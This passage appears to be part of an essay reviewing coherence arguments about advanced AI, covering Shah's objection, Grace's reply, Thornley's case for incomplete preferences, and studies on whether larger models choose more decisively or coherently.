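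Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that coherence places no limit on what a system does, because whatever it does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. A robot that lies on the ground twitching could be maximizing the utility of twitching in exactly that way. The professor who pays three bribes to end up with the job he started with could value that sequence of swaps for its own sake. So even if an advanced system is coherent, we can't infer that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, such as gathering resources.

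Grace accepts the logical point but doubts that real systems would become coherent in such strange ways. Suppose a system sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen. If it removed the inconsistency, it would probably settle on about twelve rather than start valuing one particular sequence of trades. It would also waste less effort working against itself, much as a company gets further with one chief executive than with three who take turns and reverse one another's policies. This reply is persuasive for systems that already have fairly ordinary preferences, but Shah's argument does not assume that they do.

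Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) questions the premise that only agents who maximize expected utility can avoid exploitation. Maximizing expected utility requires complete preferences, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between a car and $3,000, or between the car and $3,100. Because it prefers $3,100 to $3,000, it isn't indifferent between the car and either amount. It might swap $3,100 for the car and then the car for $3,000, and lose $100. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

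Such a policy resembles resolute choice, but Gustafsson's objection that a resolute person must act against their own preference does not apply in the same way, because an agent that refuses to swap the car for $3,000 has no preference between the two. Thornley's argument therefore leaves agents with cyclic preferences open to exploitation but removes much of the supposed pressure on agents to fill gaps in their preferences.

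Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, and they read this as a move towards complete preferences. Their test cannot establish that, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot show a gap in its preferences. GPT-4o's tie between a car and $3,000 could be indifference or a gap. Testing this would require offering slightly more than $3,000, which should break the tie if the model is indifferent.

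The evidence on whether more capable systems are more coherent is mixed, because choosing consistently between short descriptions is different from avoiding random errors in long or difficult tasks. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models learned where to go faster than they learned to follow a steady path there. They learned only by imitation, so the result is weaker evidence about systems trained with rewards for reaching a goal.
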